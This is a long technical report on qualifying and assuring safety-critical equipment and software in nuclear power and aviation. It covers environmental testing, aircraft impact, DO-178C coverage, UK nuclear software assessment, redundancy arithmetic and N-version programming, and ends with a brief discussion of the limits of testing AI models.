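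The sample must keep working throughout a seismic test. An undamaged relay can still fail if the shaking makes its contacts bounce open for a few milliseconds and send a false signal.

Next, technicians put the sample in a sealed chamber and let in steam. For equipment inside containment, they may raise the temperature to around 170°C within seconds, apply a chemical spray like the one that cools the building, and then keep the sample at lower temperatures for days or weeks. Customary margins are 8°C on the peak temperature and 10 per cent on pressure, accident radiation dose and earthquake acceleration. Instruments record the transmitter's output throughout, and the transmitter passes if its readings stay as accurate as the plant's safety analysis assumes.

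The order of the tests matters because each stress can expose damage from the one before. For example, steam may enter through a seal that heat has hardened and a simulated earthquake has cracked. If each test used a new sample, the equipment might pass them all.

Such a programme usually tests only a few samples. That is enough to find a weakness that every unit shares, such as a seal that softens in steam, but it provides very little evidence of how often individual units will fail at random.

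According to White and Konnik, the laboratory must test programmable equipment in a state that represents its actual use, including any software, and the qualification plan must specify the software version. Tests for electromagnetic interference, such as radio signals that disturb a circuit, may use a separate sample.

Several US proposals would change the stresses these tests must cover. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would define design-basis events so that applicants can sort events by how often they are likely to start, and would carry that definition into 10 CFR 50.49. The change would bind future applicants, and existing plants could adopt it voluntarily. The NRC expects it to reduce unnecessary conservatism for rare events and remove some events that are not credible. The change would also make the severity of a steam test depend partly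 on a frequency estimate, which is uncertain for rare events. A separate September 2026 proposal includes a graded approach to earthquake design (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

The first major reactor rule to become final under Executive Order 14300 lets applicants use test data from demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War, according to gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*. The NRC will still evaluate the commercial design independently and will have to determine how closely the demonstration equipment matches the commercial product.

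### Aviation's tests: DO-160 and DO-254

Aircraft equipment goes through the tests in DO-160, an RTCA standard that covers temperature, altitude, humidity, vibration, shock, water, sand, salt fog, icing, power-supply disturbances, radio interference and lightning. The manufacturer chooses a category for each test according to where the equipment will sit. A computer in a heated, pressurised bay gets a mild temperature test, while a sensor in the unpressurised tail may have to work at −55°C.

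The pass criterion can change with the severity of the stress. In the shock tests, a typical unit has to keep working after a 6 g jolt, about what a hard landing might cause. At 20 g, which represents a crash, it may stop working but must stay attached to its mounting so it does not hit anyone.

DO-160 has no counterpart to the nuclear industry's 40-year ageing programme. Airlines can remove and repair a unit, and may find a fault from one flight before the next. A transmitter in containment, however, may sit for decades before an accident in which it must work. Aviation therefore relies more on maintenance and service records to deal with wear.

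An environmental test also cannot show that a complicated chip was designed correctly. DO-254, RTCA's guidance on design assurance for airborne electronic hardware, addresses this. Under DO-254, a device is simple if tests and analysis can establish that it behaves correctly in all foreseeable conditions, and complex otherwise. A chip that combines two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years, even if the chip's output did not depend on earlier inputs.

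For a complex device, the developer writes requirements, traces each one to the design and to a test, controls changes and has the work reviewed. Levels A and B require additional analysis, such as checking that the tests have exercised every element of the design. Developers assure software in much the same way.

### Aircraft, pulses, storms and gunfire

Hardening, like qualification, involves defining a threat, testing or calculating its effects, and then comparing the result with a criterion. The standards vary a great deal in how precisely they specify these steps.

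| Threat | Defined stress | Test or analysis | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner striking a new US reactor | Large long-distance airliner with a typical fuel load, at a speed and angle that pilots could manage near the ground | Realistic calculation for the particular design | Core stays cooled or containment stays intact, and spent fuel stays cooled or its pool stays intact |
| Electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, at a US military site | Electric field of about 50,000 volts per metre, rising within nanoseconds | Measurement of the shielding, and current pulses sent into the cables | Field cut by at least 80 decibels, leftover currents below a limit, no damage or disruption to essential equipment |
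| Geomagnetic storm over the North American grid | Field of 8 volts per kilometre, about once a century, adjusted for latitude and local ground | Simulation of the network and of heating in transformers | No voltage collapse or spreading blackout |
| Attack on a major US substation | Set by the owner for each site | Evaluation of threats and weak points, with outside review | A security plan, with no numerical limit |

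#### Aircraft impact

To check a wall, an engineer needs to know the force on it at each moment of the crash. The usual method comes from the engineer J. D. Riera, who assumed that an aircraft crumples only where it touches the wall while the rest stays rigid and slows down. The force is then

F = P + αμV²

where P is the force needed to crush the fuselage, μ is the mass per metre of the part about to hit, and V is the speed of the part still uncrushed. Riera's original formula had no α, which amounts to setting it at 1. Other engineers argued for a correction, in one case for 0.5, which would have halved the main term. They had no experiment to settle the matter.

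On 19 April 1988, Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico drove an F-4 Phantom fighter into a concrete block at 215 metres per second. *Full-Scale Aircraft Impact Test for Evaluation of Impact Forces* (von Riesemann, Parrish and colleagues, 1989) reports that rockets pushed the aircraft along a track, and that it carried water in place of fuel and weighed 19 tonnes at impact. The block was 3.66 metres thick and weighed 469 tonnes with its platform. It floated on air bearings that almost eliminated friction, so the team could work out the force from the block's mass and acceleration.

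In *Full-Scale Aircraft Impact Test for Evaluation of Impact Force*, Muto, Sugano and colleagues (1989) compared that result with the force they derived from sensors on the aircraft. The two agreed best with α at about 0.9, so Riera's formula needed only a slight correction. If the mass is spread evenly along the aircraft's 17.7 metres, the main term at the initial speed is about 45 million newtons, roughly the weight of 4,500 tonnes. The fuselage was three to four times easier to crush than earlier analysts had calculated, but this hardly affected the total force.

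In the 1988 rocket-sled test, an F-4 disintegrated against a concrete block, and its engines dented the concrete by at most 60 millimetres. This is weak evidence that a reactor building can withstand an airliner. The block was thicker than a typical containment wall and free to slide, so most of the energy went into moving it. A large airliner can also weigh more than ten times as much as the F-4. Sandia National Laboratories' *Footage of 1988 rocket-sled test* states that the test was not meant to show how any structure would survive and did not cover fire. The test was useful because it checked a formula that engineers can apply to other aircraft and walls.

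The reactor designer makes such calculations for the aircraft impact assessment required by 10 CFR 50.150. The design must meet the rule's criterion with reduced reliance on operator actions. The designer must send the NRC a description of the protective features and how they meet the rule, but not the full assessment. Inspectors check the assessment's method and results separately from the licensing review, under an inspection procedure from the NRC (2020).

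The requirement will lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it, by up to five years, according to eCFR's *Aircraft impact assessment*. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) gives several reasons for letting it lapse: the agency never considered the requirement necessary for adequate protection, stronger cockpit doors and airport security have made an attack less likely, and another rule already requires plans for large fires and explosions. Commenters objected that those plans cover the response to an impact, not the design of the building. The NRC agreed that the two rules have "slightly different objectives" but kept its position. The objection has some force, since a plant's walls are harder to change than its emergency plans.

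#### Electromagnetic pulses and geomagnetic storms

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces a brief, intense electromagnetic pulse over a wide area. Long cables pick it up and carry damaging currents into equipment. Military engineers enclose the equipment in a metal shield and fit a surge protector wherever a cable enters. A shield that reduces the field by 80 decibels cuts it to one ten-thousandth, from 50,000 volts per metre to 5. To test the surge protectors, engineers send large current pulses into each cable from outside the shield and measure how much current gets through. US civilian nuclear plants do not have to be protected this way, because 10 CFR 50.13 exempts licensees from designing against attack by an enemy of the United States.

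Geomagnetic storms are slower. When a cloud of charged gas from the sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, it creates a weak electric field along the ground that can last for hours. Over a 200-kilometre power line, 8 volts per kilometre adds up to 1,600 volts. If the circuit has a resistance of 8 ohms, 200 amperes of nearly direct current will flow through transformers designed for alternating current. The transformers then overheat and disturb the network's voltage. On 13 March 1989 a storm brought down Quebec's grid within about 90 seconds and left some six million people without power.

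The North American standard, TPL-007, requires planners to simulate a once-a-century storm. They scale the 8-volt figure down for places farther from the magnetic pole, to a tenth of its value at a geomagnetic latitude of 40 degrees. They also study a transformer's heating if the current through it would reach 75 amperes per phase. The physics of the currents is well understood, but the size of a once-a-century storm is less certain because good magnetic records cover only a few decades.

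#### Physical attacks on substations

In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. Federal regulators then ordered a physical security standard, CIP-014. Owners of large substations must identify those whose loss could cause instability or a spreading blackout, assess the threats to those sites, write a security plan and have outside reviewers check the work.

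CIP-014 does not specify what weapon a fence or wall has to stop. An owner can buy a barrier with a bullet-resistance rating, and one common rating requires it to stop five shots from a military rifle. But attackers, unlike earthquakes, can choose the weakest point. They might bring a more powerful weapon, shoot from higher ground or cut the control cables instead. CIP-014 also covers only sites that matter to the wider grid. Gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers in December 2022 without causing a wider blackout.

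### Fukushima: a wave above the design basis

When the earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the control rods went in automatically and shut down the three running reactors. The emergency diesel generators started when the outside power supply failed. The shaking exceeded the design values at some of the reactors, but the margins appear to have been sufficient.

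The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later. The plant's original design allowed for a wave of about 3 metres, and its owner, TEPCO, raised this to 5.7 metres in 2002. The water reached about 14 metres and flooded buildings that stood 10 metres above the sea. It disabled pumps, switchboards and batteries, many of them in basements. Only one of the site's emergency diesel generators kept supplying power. Without cooling, the fuel in all three reactors melted.

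The mistake at Fukushima Daiichi was in defining the stresses the equipment had to withstand. Nobody had specified that the generators or their switchboards should work under water, so better testing of the generators would not have changed the outcome. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that an earthquake off the coast could send a wave of up to 15.7 metres to the site, but it asked for further study instead of building defences. The Onagawa plant, closer to the epicentre, met a wave of about 13 metres. Its builders had put it on ground about 14 metres high, and it shut down safely.

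### The A320: radiation and a software update

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark began to descend without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected the descent after several seconds, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025). Investigators focused on an elevator aileron computer, which moves control surfaces on the tail and wings.

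Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". A fast particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1, without damaging the chip. The elevators might move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025). European and US regulators ordered immediate action. About 6,000 aircraft needed a software or hardware fix, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). The US order covered about 545 of them, as FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports.

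Radiation was a known hazard and the A320 had been in service since 1988, but its software had changed. EASA (2026) attributes the susceptibility to an update in one of the onboard computers. Software determines what happens after a particle flips a bit. For example, an older version might recalculate a value many times a second, so that an error soon disappears, while a newer one might store the value and keep using it. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among system safety engineers, one contributor suggests that a condition in the new code could in theory be more exposed to such errors than the code it replaced.

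The bit flipped at random, but the weakness was systematic, shared by every aircraft with that version of the computer. DO-160 testing might not have revealed it, because the standard has no test for particle radiation, which manufacturers assess separately. The case supports the nuclear standard's requirement to record the software version, because a test of the computer with the old program is not full evidence for the same computer with a new one.

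### What an AI model lacks

A computer that runs an AI model can go through all of these tests. If it passes after engineers shake it, heat it and expose it to interference, that is good evidence that it will deliver the model's output during an earthquake. The tests don't show whether the output is right, and similar tests for that are much harder to design.

Hardware tests depend on a specimen that represents the product. An AI model has an advantage here because its weights can be copied exactly and do not wear out. But the specimen must also include everything else that affects the output: the instructions given to the model, the documents it searches, the tools it can use and the software that runs it. If the supplier changes any of these, the plant has a different product from the one it tested, as the A320's operators did. An owner can prevent this by freezing the whole configuration.

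The known physics behind hardware tests is harder to replace when testing AI. Engineers can use 24 days in an oven to represent 40 years of ageing because they have the Arrhenius formula, and they can apply the F-4 test results to other aircraft using Riera's formula. When an assumption is wrong, they can calculate how much difference it makes. AI researchers have found consistent relationships between a model's size, its training data and its average error, but these do not predict which inputs will produce a dangerous answer. A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time on its test data could do much worse on a kind of accident missing from that data, and no accepted formula predicts how much worse.

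It is also difficult to define a bounded stress for AI software. Steam tests work partly because a seal that holds at 170°C will normally hold at 150°C. Hardware has exceptions, such as a cabinet that resonates at one frequency, but engineers know to look for them. Questions put to a language model can't be ranked in this way, because the model may answer a difficult question correctly and then fail on a simpler one or on a rewording. Sensor readings are easier to bound, because an owner can set a permitted range for each. But 20 sensors with only ten possible readings each produce 10²⁰ combinations, which is too many to test, and a neural network's worst error may occur in the middle of the permitted range, where a test at the limits would miss it.

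## Assuring conventional software by its development process

Engineers cannot heat or shake a conventional program in a laboratory to find out how it will behave in an accident, just as they cannot with an AI model. For about forty years, they have instead controlled how programs are written and checked the result of each step. Aviation and nuclear regulators both accept evidence from this process, but they rely on it to different degrees.

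### Why a program cannot be tested like a pump

Software fails only through systematic faults, which every copy of the program shares, rather than through wear. A backup computer running the same program therefore offers little protection, according to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Tests also reveal less about software than about conventional equipment. A program can give the right answer at 104 and 106 bar and the wrong one at 105 if a programmer has treated that value as a special case. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group that advised the UK government, describes this discontinuity as the main difference between computers and conventional equipment. Because of it, a successful test implies less about untested inputs,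 and the effect of a change is harder to predict. The group concluded that designers must assume that even fairly small programs contain faults.

### DO-178C, from requirement to test

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets objectives and lets the developer choose the methods. Suppose a company is writing the program that shuts down an aircraft's auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that supplies electricity on the ground. The company first writes plans for development, checking and record-keeping, and gets the regulator's agreement to them.

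The aircraft's safety assessment produces a system requirement that the turbine must not run without oil. The software team turns this into a high-level requirement, such as shutting the turbine down within one second if the oil pressure drops below 2 bar at operating speed. Designers then write low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. One might be to read the sensor 50 times a second and shut the turbine down after ten low readings in a row. Programmers write source code to match, and a compiler translates it into instructions the computer can run.

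Traceability links these steps in both directions. Every requirement must lead to code and a test, and all code must lead back to a requirement, as Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains. (A trained neural network has no lines of code to trace like this.) Some requirements, such as the ten readings in a row, come from the designers and do not trace directly to a higher-level requirement. The team must pass these to the safety engineers, who check whether they create a new hazard.

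Reviewers compare each product with the one before it, checking low-level requirements against high-level ones and then code against low-level requirements. Testers write their tests from the requirements instead of the code. They try pressures on either side of a limit, such as 1.9 and 2.1 bar, and abnormal inputs, such as a disconnected sensor. Throughout the project, the company records which versions of the documents and files belong together, and quality staff check that everyone has followed the plans.

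Much of the outside checking in the United States has come from engineers whom the FAA approves but the manufacturer employs. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), the computer scientist John Rushby accepts that this arrangement can look like a conflict of interest, but notes that these engineers may know the system better than an outsider would.

The number of objectives depends on the design assurance level. Some objectives require a check by someone who did not produce the item.

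| Level | Objectives | Checked independently | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
| B | 69 | 18 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | None |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B. One requires the strictest form of coverage, and the other requires a check on any instructions the compiler has added that match nothing in the source code. The two levels differ more in how much independent checking they require. At Level D, the developer tests the program against its high-level requirements but does not have to review the source code. The previous edition, DO-178B, which applied to many aircraft still flying, had 66, 65, 57 and 28 objectives for Levels A to D, by Rushby's count.

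### Coverage of a three-condition shutdown rule

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. At Level A, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Oil pressure is naturally low while a turbine is starting, so the full shutdown rule might be:

shut down = fire handle pulled OR (oil pressure low AND turbine at speed)

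Three conditions give eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Fire handle pulled | Oil pressure low | Turbine at speed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Shut down |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Keep running |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Keep running |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Shut down |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in oil pressure and give different results, so oil pressure alone can change the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for turbine speed, and tests 3 and 4 for the fire handle. The reduction in tests grows with the number of conditions. In a six-condition example from the software-testing company LDRA, seven tests can replace 64.

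Suppose the programmer forgot about turbine speed and wrote "fire handle pulled OR oil pressure low". Tests 1 and 2 would satisfy Level B's coverage rule for this decision, and the faulty program would pass both. Test 3 would expose the mistake, because the program would shut the turbine down during every start.

However, MC/DC does not guarantee that anyone will run test 3. Engineers measure coverage on the code as written, and the faulty code has only two conditions. Three tests, all at operating speed, could cover it completely, and the program would pass them all. Finding something missing from the code depends on testers who work carefully through the requirements.

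Coverage is better at finding code that should not be there. If a programmer had left in a switch that disables the oil check during workshop trials, tests written from the requirements would never use it. The coverage report would show a condition that had never affected the result, and someone would have to explain or remove it. Rushby considers finding such code one of two less obvious purposes of MC/DC. The other is to force the team to write requirements almost as detailed as the code, since vague requirements would not produce enough tests.

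If 2 bar is the wrong limit, the program would meet every objective and still let the turbine destroy itself.

### Tools and formal methods

The tools used to build and test software can introduce errors or fail to detect them. If developers use a tool to replace or automate a required step without checking its output, they must qualify the tool, meaning show that it is reliable enough. According to Rushby, most compilers are unqualified, which is one reason developers have to test the finished program so extensively. DO-178C has companion documents on tools (DO-330) and formal methods (DO-333), as AdaCore's *What is DO-178C* explains.

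Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a program or design has a stated property for every possible input. For the turbine, an analyst might prove that low oil pressure alone can never cause a shutdown during a start. To count towards certification, the method must be sound, meaning that it never misses an error of the kind it looks for, though it may raise false alarms. The consultancy Adelard illustrates the appeal of formal methods with a SIL 2 system in continuous use, which is allowed one dangerous failure in a million hours. That is more than a century, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a fault that causes failures this rarely.

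### The nuclear standards and the UK's two-part approach

The nuclear industry wrote its own software standard at about the same time as aviation. According to Welbourne's *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, work on IEC 880 began around 1980 and the standard appeared in 1986. Its successor, IEC 60880, covers software for Category A functions such as reactor trip, and a companion standard, IEC 62138, covers Categories B and C. IEC 60880 follows much the same sequence of requirements, design, code and tests as DO-178C, but gives more advice on the design itself and favours simple, predictable programs.

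In the United States, IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds rules for computers to the general criteria of IEEE 603. The rules cover independent checking of the software, version control, and communication between redundant channels, which must not let a fault in one channel disable another. The NRC endorses the 2016 edition of IEEE 7-4.3.2, with some exceptions, in a regulatory guide.

UK inspectors expect two separate bodies of evidence. For the first, "production excellence", the supplier shows that it followed good standards, managed quality and tested every function, much as under DO-178C. For the second, "independent confidence-building measures", a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished software, preferably with different methods from the supplier's. ONR expects this team to review the development process and the tests, and to analyse the source code of the most important systems.

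If the independent team finds many faults, the licensee must correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. Strong evidence from either the production process or the independent checks can reduce what inspectors expect of the other, but both must be sound. ONR gives 12 months as an example of how long a reactor's main safety computer might run on site before the plant begins active commissioning.

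Without a strong justification, an owner should claim a PFD no better than about 0.3, which means assuming that the system fails on nearly one demand in three. ONR considers 10⁻⁴ the best justifiable claim for a single computer-based safety system with both kinds of evidence.

### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor in Suffolk that began generating in 1995, was the first UK reactor with a computerised primary shutdown system. Wilson's *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* describes the system, which has four voting channels and calculates values that no sensor can measure directly, including how close the fuel is to losing its cooling through steam forming on its surface. A secondary protection system uses wired hardware without computers.

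In an open letter reported by The Independent, the British Computer Society argued that the software was too long and complex to be completely reliable. Members of the government's advisory committee on nuclear safety feared that it would contain undetected design faults and that the secondary system would not be a sufficient backup, according to another report in The Independent. A minister told Parliament that inspectors would not consent to the software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case, according to Hansard.

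The regulators had learnt from Canada. At the Darlington plant near Toronto, designers had nearly finished two computer-based shutdown systems when the regulator asked for much more evidence. Engineers then rewrote the requirements in formal logic, analysed the code and ran the software against randomly generated plant conditions to show about 10,000 successful trips. Under ONR's present rule, claiming a PFD of 10⁻⁴ with 99 per cent confidence requires about 46,000 tests without a failure, so 10,000 tests would support a claim of only about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. Welbourne understood that the PFD claimed for each Darlington system was about 10⁻⁴, so the claim also depended on the analysis of the code and design.

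For Sizewell B, reviewers went through the documents and code and traced the requirements to the finished program. Analysts also examined the code with MALPAS, a tool that translates a program into a mathematical form and compares it with its specification. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes this work. Nuclear Electric then checked that the instructions stored in the computer's memory chips matched the source code, because a compiler error could have made the installed program different from the analysed one. Testers also ran the system through simulated plant disturbances.

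The reliability claim for the software was modest. According to ONR, protection overall needed a PFD of 10⁻⁷, which typically meant 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary. The computerised primary system had the weaker target, even though it covered every fault in the station's design. Multiplying the two figures was acceptable because the secondary system was simple hardware and unlikely to fail on the same occasions as the primary. ONR still considers it an open question whether anyone can justify multiplying the figures for two complex computer systems. Where the target is stricter than 10⁻⁴, the regulator normally expects a simple hardware backup.

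The UK still uses this approach. In 2020 the engineering company Atkins won the contract to assess the protection software for Hinkley Point C. The software must pass this assessment before operators load any fuel. Atkins planned its largest formal proof so far with MALPAS, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020).

### Whether a good process shows a good product

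Aviation sets its targets as failure rates, but the DO-178C objectives concern correctness. A developer must meet more objectives at Level A than at Level C, but no calculation shows that the extra work reduces the failure rate from 10⁻⁵ per hour to 10⁻⁹. A review for ONR repeats an earlier NRC report's criticism that the FAA examines development processes and documents instead of evaluating the risk from the delivered software. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that compliance with the standards of the 1990s alone could not confirm that a system was fit for purpose.

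Little public data exists to answer these critics. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no published defect rates for any level, 22 years after that edition appeared. One of the few comparisons he could cite was Andy German's report on automated code analysis of software for the C-130J military transport. German found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B. This is only weak evidence against the extra work required at Level A, because an anomaly need not be dangerous and that work may remove other kinds of fault.

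Software can also pass certification with a serious flaw. On 1 August 2005, a Boeing 777 pitched up without a command after leaving Perth, Australia. One of its motion sensors had failed four years earlier, and the computer had been ignoring its readings. When a second sensor failed, a software error let the computer use those false readings again. The pilots disconnected the autopilot and landed safely. Daniels cites the flight as a reason to suspect that airlines have depended more on their pilots and less on their automation than people suppose.

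The service record is the best evidence in the standard's favour. Daniels counted more than 22,000 certified jets in service and found no passenger flight on which investigators had blamed the loss of the aircraft on software failure. Ten years later, in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) still knew of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by developers failing to check software properly against its requirements.

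This record depends on what counts as a software failure. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway with one main wheel touching down about nine seconds before the other. The software delayed the braking systems, as its requirements specified, because its conditions for treating the aircraft as on the ground had not been met. The aircraft ran off the runway and two people died. The 737 MAX software also did what its requirements specified. A count of programming errors alone can leave out both cases, even though the software contributed to the accidents.

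Nuclear experience supports the same conclusion. Welbourne reports that engineers changed the control software of one of the UK's gas-cooled reactors many times to make it do something different, but that none of the changes corrected a software error. He also cites 100 plant-years of successful operation for SPIN, a French computer-based protection system with a claimed PFD of about 10⁻⁴. Even if each plant had needed protection ten times a year, that would be only 1,000 demands, far too few to confirm the claim.

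Rushby offers several reasons why the aviation process seems to work. Investigators study every accident and incident, and committees put the lessons into later standards. New aircraft resemble old ones, with major changes only every 10 or 20 years. A small number of experienced companies write most of the software, and aircraft manufacturers supervise them closely. If these practices account for much of the safety, a newcomer could follow DO-178C fully and still produce less safe software. In 2011, Rushby was already worried about manufacturers outsourcing work to companies without this tradition.

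He also proposes a way to connect correctness with failure rates. A perfect program, in his sense, would never cause a safety failure however long it ran, even if its written requirements were wrong. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but more checking can make it more probable. Since a perfect program never fails:

P(failure) ≤ P(program is imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators in effect set the first factor to 1 and use tests to show that the second is below about 10⁻³. If they accepted that good development reduced the first factor to 0.1, tests would only have to show that the second is below about 10⁻². Aviation regulators instead in effect set the second factor to 1. They assume that an imperfect program will fail, so the development process has to make imperfection extremely unlikely.

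Rushby doubts that DO-178B achieves 10⁻⁹ this way. He estimates from recorded incidents that recent aircraft software may fail about once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), or more often. Developers also test the complete aircraft extensively, although they claim no credit for it under DO-178B. If those tests hold the second factor below 10⁻³, the process needs to supply only about 10⁻⁴ to reach that rate. These figures are rough, and Rushby admits to simplifications such as treating rates per hour as probabilities per demand. But they suggest that a Level A process leaves perhaps a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous fault, which is valuable but far from one in a billion.

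For the same reason, a good service record needs process evidence beside it. Rushby's *Explaining Certification* uses the example of the A320 family, which had then flown about 100 million hours. On its own, that record supports a catastrophic failure rate of no better than about 10⁻⁸ per hour and gives little confidence about the next billion hours. Expecting the record to continue requires some other reason to trust the software, such as a careful development process.

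The objection is therefore only partly right. The process is good at making code match its requirements, as decades of service support. Following it is much weaker evidence that the requirements are safe, and weaker still that the software achieves a particular failure rate. The UK approach handles the objection better because independent analysts examine the finished product, although they too can miss a hazard that nobody wrote down.

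### What the process costs

*AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024) cites others' estimates that safety-critical software can cost as much as 20 to 30 times more than ordinary software, but does not explain which costs or projects those estimates compare.

CORYS's *Hinkley Point nearing a milestone in verification and validation of safety I&C* reports that the contractor spent three years checking the first version of Hinkley Point C's safety control software with a team of five to fourteen people, or 15 to 42 person-years. The latest documentation ran to more than 60,000 pages. These are the contractor's own figures, and they cover one part of the checking and none of the design or programming.

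Cheaper methods might work just as well, but nobody knows which DO-178C objectives prevent the most faults. Daniels suggested an experiment in which one team would check an existing open-source program to Level D, while another would check it to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A. Both teams would record the defects they found and the hours they worked. Until someone has such data, he warned, a company that drops an objective to save money may be dropping the one that prevents the most faults.

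## Putting a number on reliability

The targets for safety functions are failure rates, which a good development process does not by itself establish. For hardware, engineers calculate the rate from records of how often similar parts fail and from how the parts are connected. For software, they have to run the program many times and count the failures, and demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs.

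### Redundant channels and shared causes

If one channel of a reactor trip system suffers a dangerous hidden failure once in a million hours, and technicians test it once a year, its average PFD is 4.4 × 10⁻³. The formula is the same as for the feedwater pump, λT/2, where λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests.

With a second channel that can trip the reactor alone, the function fails only if both channels have failed. The chance that a channel has failed by time t after a test is about λt. If the two fail independently, the chance that both have failed is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 between tests, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. This is a little more than the square of the single-channel figure, because both channels are most likely to have failed shortly before the next annual test.

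Real channels share things such as a room, a maintenance crew or a batch of components. Engineers account for this with a factor β, the fraction of failures that disable both channels at once. IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating β from features such as physical separation, and the result is usually between 1 and 10 per cent.

| Arrangement | Average PFD | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | λT/2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
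| Two channels, independent | (λT)²/3 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two channels, β = 5% | [(1 − β)λT]²/3 + βλT/2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three channels, β = 5% | [(1 − β)λT]³/4 + βλT/2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

If one failure in 20 has a shared cause, the pair is about nine times as likely to fail as it would be if all failures were independent. A third channel then adds almost no protection, because the shared failures disable it too. Halving β lowers the two-channel figure to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, so spending money on separating the channels improves reliability more than buying another copy.

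If every channel runs the same program, β is 100 per cent for a fault in that program. Duplicating the channels still protects against a computer breaking down, but not against the fault.

The NRC does not expect applicants to estimate how likely such a fault is. Under a policy from 1993, they assume the fault disables every channel running the program during each accident in the safety analysis, and they calculate realistically what would happen. If the result is unacceptable, the plant needs another way to perform the function, one that the same fault is unlikely to disable. This backup can be lower-grade equipment if its quality is good enough. The control room also needs displays and manual controls that do not depend on the software. In 2023 the Commission widened the policy so that applicants can use a risk assessment to argue that a particular common-cause failure matters too little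 to need a full backup. The risk assessment does not require a failure rate for the software either, because the analyst can set the probability of the failure to 1 and see how much the plant's risk rises.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If identical copies of a program share every fault, an obvious remedy is to make them different. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Airbus used two such programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. The expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently.

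In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested in the 1980s whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already gone through several million tests.

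Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But in 1,255 of the million cases, two or more programs failed together. If they had failed independently, at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor grasp of numerical analysis rather than a flaw in the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clean up.

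The published figures also allow an estimate of β. On average, a program shared about 2 per cent of its failures with any one other program, which is no worse than well-separated hardware. But pairs varied enormously. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them too. Many other pairs never failed together. A buyer of two versions would not know beforehand which kind of pair they had.

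The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming, and several of his former students objected. They called the students' programming casual and the testing inadequate, argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and said their own experiments had given different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as its proponents had published it, and that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with reported failure rates. They found no sign that the critics had tested whether programs failed independently. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, did test for independence and also rejected it.

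The critics had a better objection to how Knight and Leveson counted failures. They counted a group of three programs as failing a case whenever at least two were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed. That is reasonable for an aircraft that needs a command every fraction of a second, because having no agreed answer is a failure. But a system with a safe state can stop when its programs disagree. Swedish State Railways used a pair of signalling programs this way, turning the lights red if their results differed.

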